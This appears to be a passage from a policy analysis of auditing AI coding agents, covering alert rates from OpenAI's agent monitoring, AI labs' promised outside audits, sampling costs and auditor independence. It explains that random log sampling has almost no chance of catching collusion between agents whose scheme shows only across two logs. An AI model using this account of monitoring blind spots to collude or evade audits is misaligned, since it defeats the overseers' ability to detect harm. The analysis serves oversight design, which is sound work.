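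OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents produced far fewer alerts. IT Brief Australia reported that it raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts over five months, which is about seven a day, or at most one for every 10,000 records. If a pairwise audit raised alerts at that rate, 719,400 pairs would produce about 72, which people could review in 36 hours. But a low alert rate doesn't measure how much the system misses, and nobody has shown that a pairwise auditor could reach such a rate and still catch collusion.

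OpenAI is also developing ways to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to a page. This would save time in an emergency, but more false alarms would interrupt work before anyone had checked them.

### The outside audits promised to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The promise follows an agreement they signed in September, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary.

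Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the labs' commitments that now have dates. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor, and publish a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. None of these commitments sets a budget for the audit or specifies which models or runs, or what share of agents' logs, the auditor must examine. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

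A company could therefore keep its promise with a very small audit or a very large one. Examining ten million logs would cost about $3 billion at the Hugging Face investigation's cost per log, while a one-cent check of each would cost $100,000. An auditor with about $920,000 could examine 3,000 randomly chosen logs in depth. If the auditor found no harm and had missed none, it could be 95% confident that fewer than one log in 1,000 contained harm.

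Such a sample would provide useful evidence about single agents but almost none about collusion. If an auditor could detect a scheme only by reading two particular logs among the ten million together, the chance that the sample included both would be about one in 11 million. An auditor looking for collusion would do better to pick whole networks at random and read all the logs from each.

An outside auditor also needs more than money. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI supplied the logs, set the dates and the token limits, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The first 285 logs contained only about a third of the relevant activity, and a larger budget for reading them would not have changed that. The investigators also write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement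 calls. An auditor paid by the company could face more pressure of this kind. Contracts for the promised audits would therefore need to guarantee access to complete logs and enough computing capacity to read them, as well as funding.
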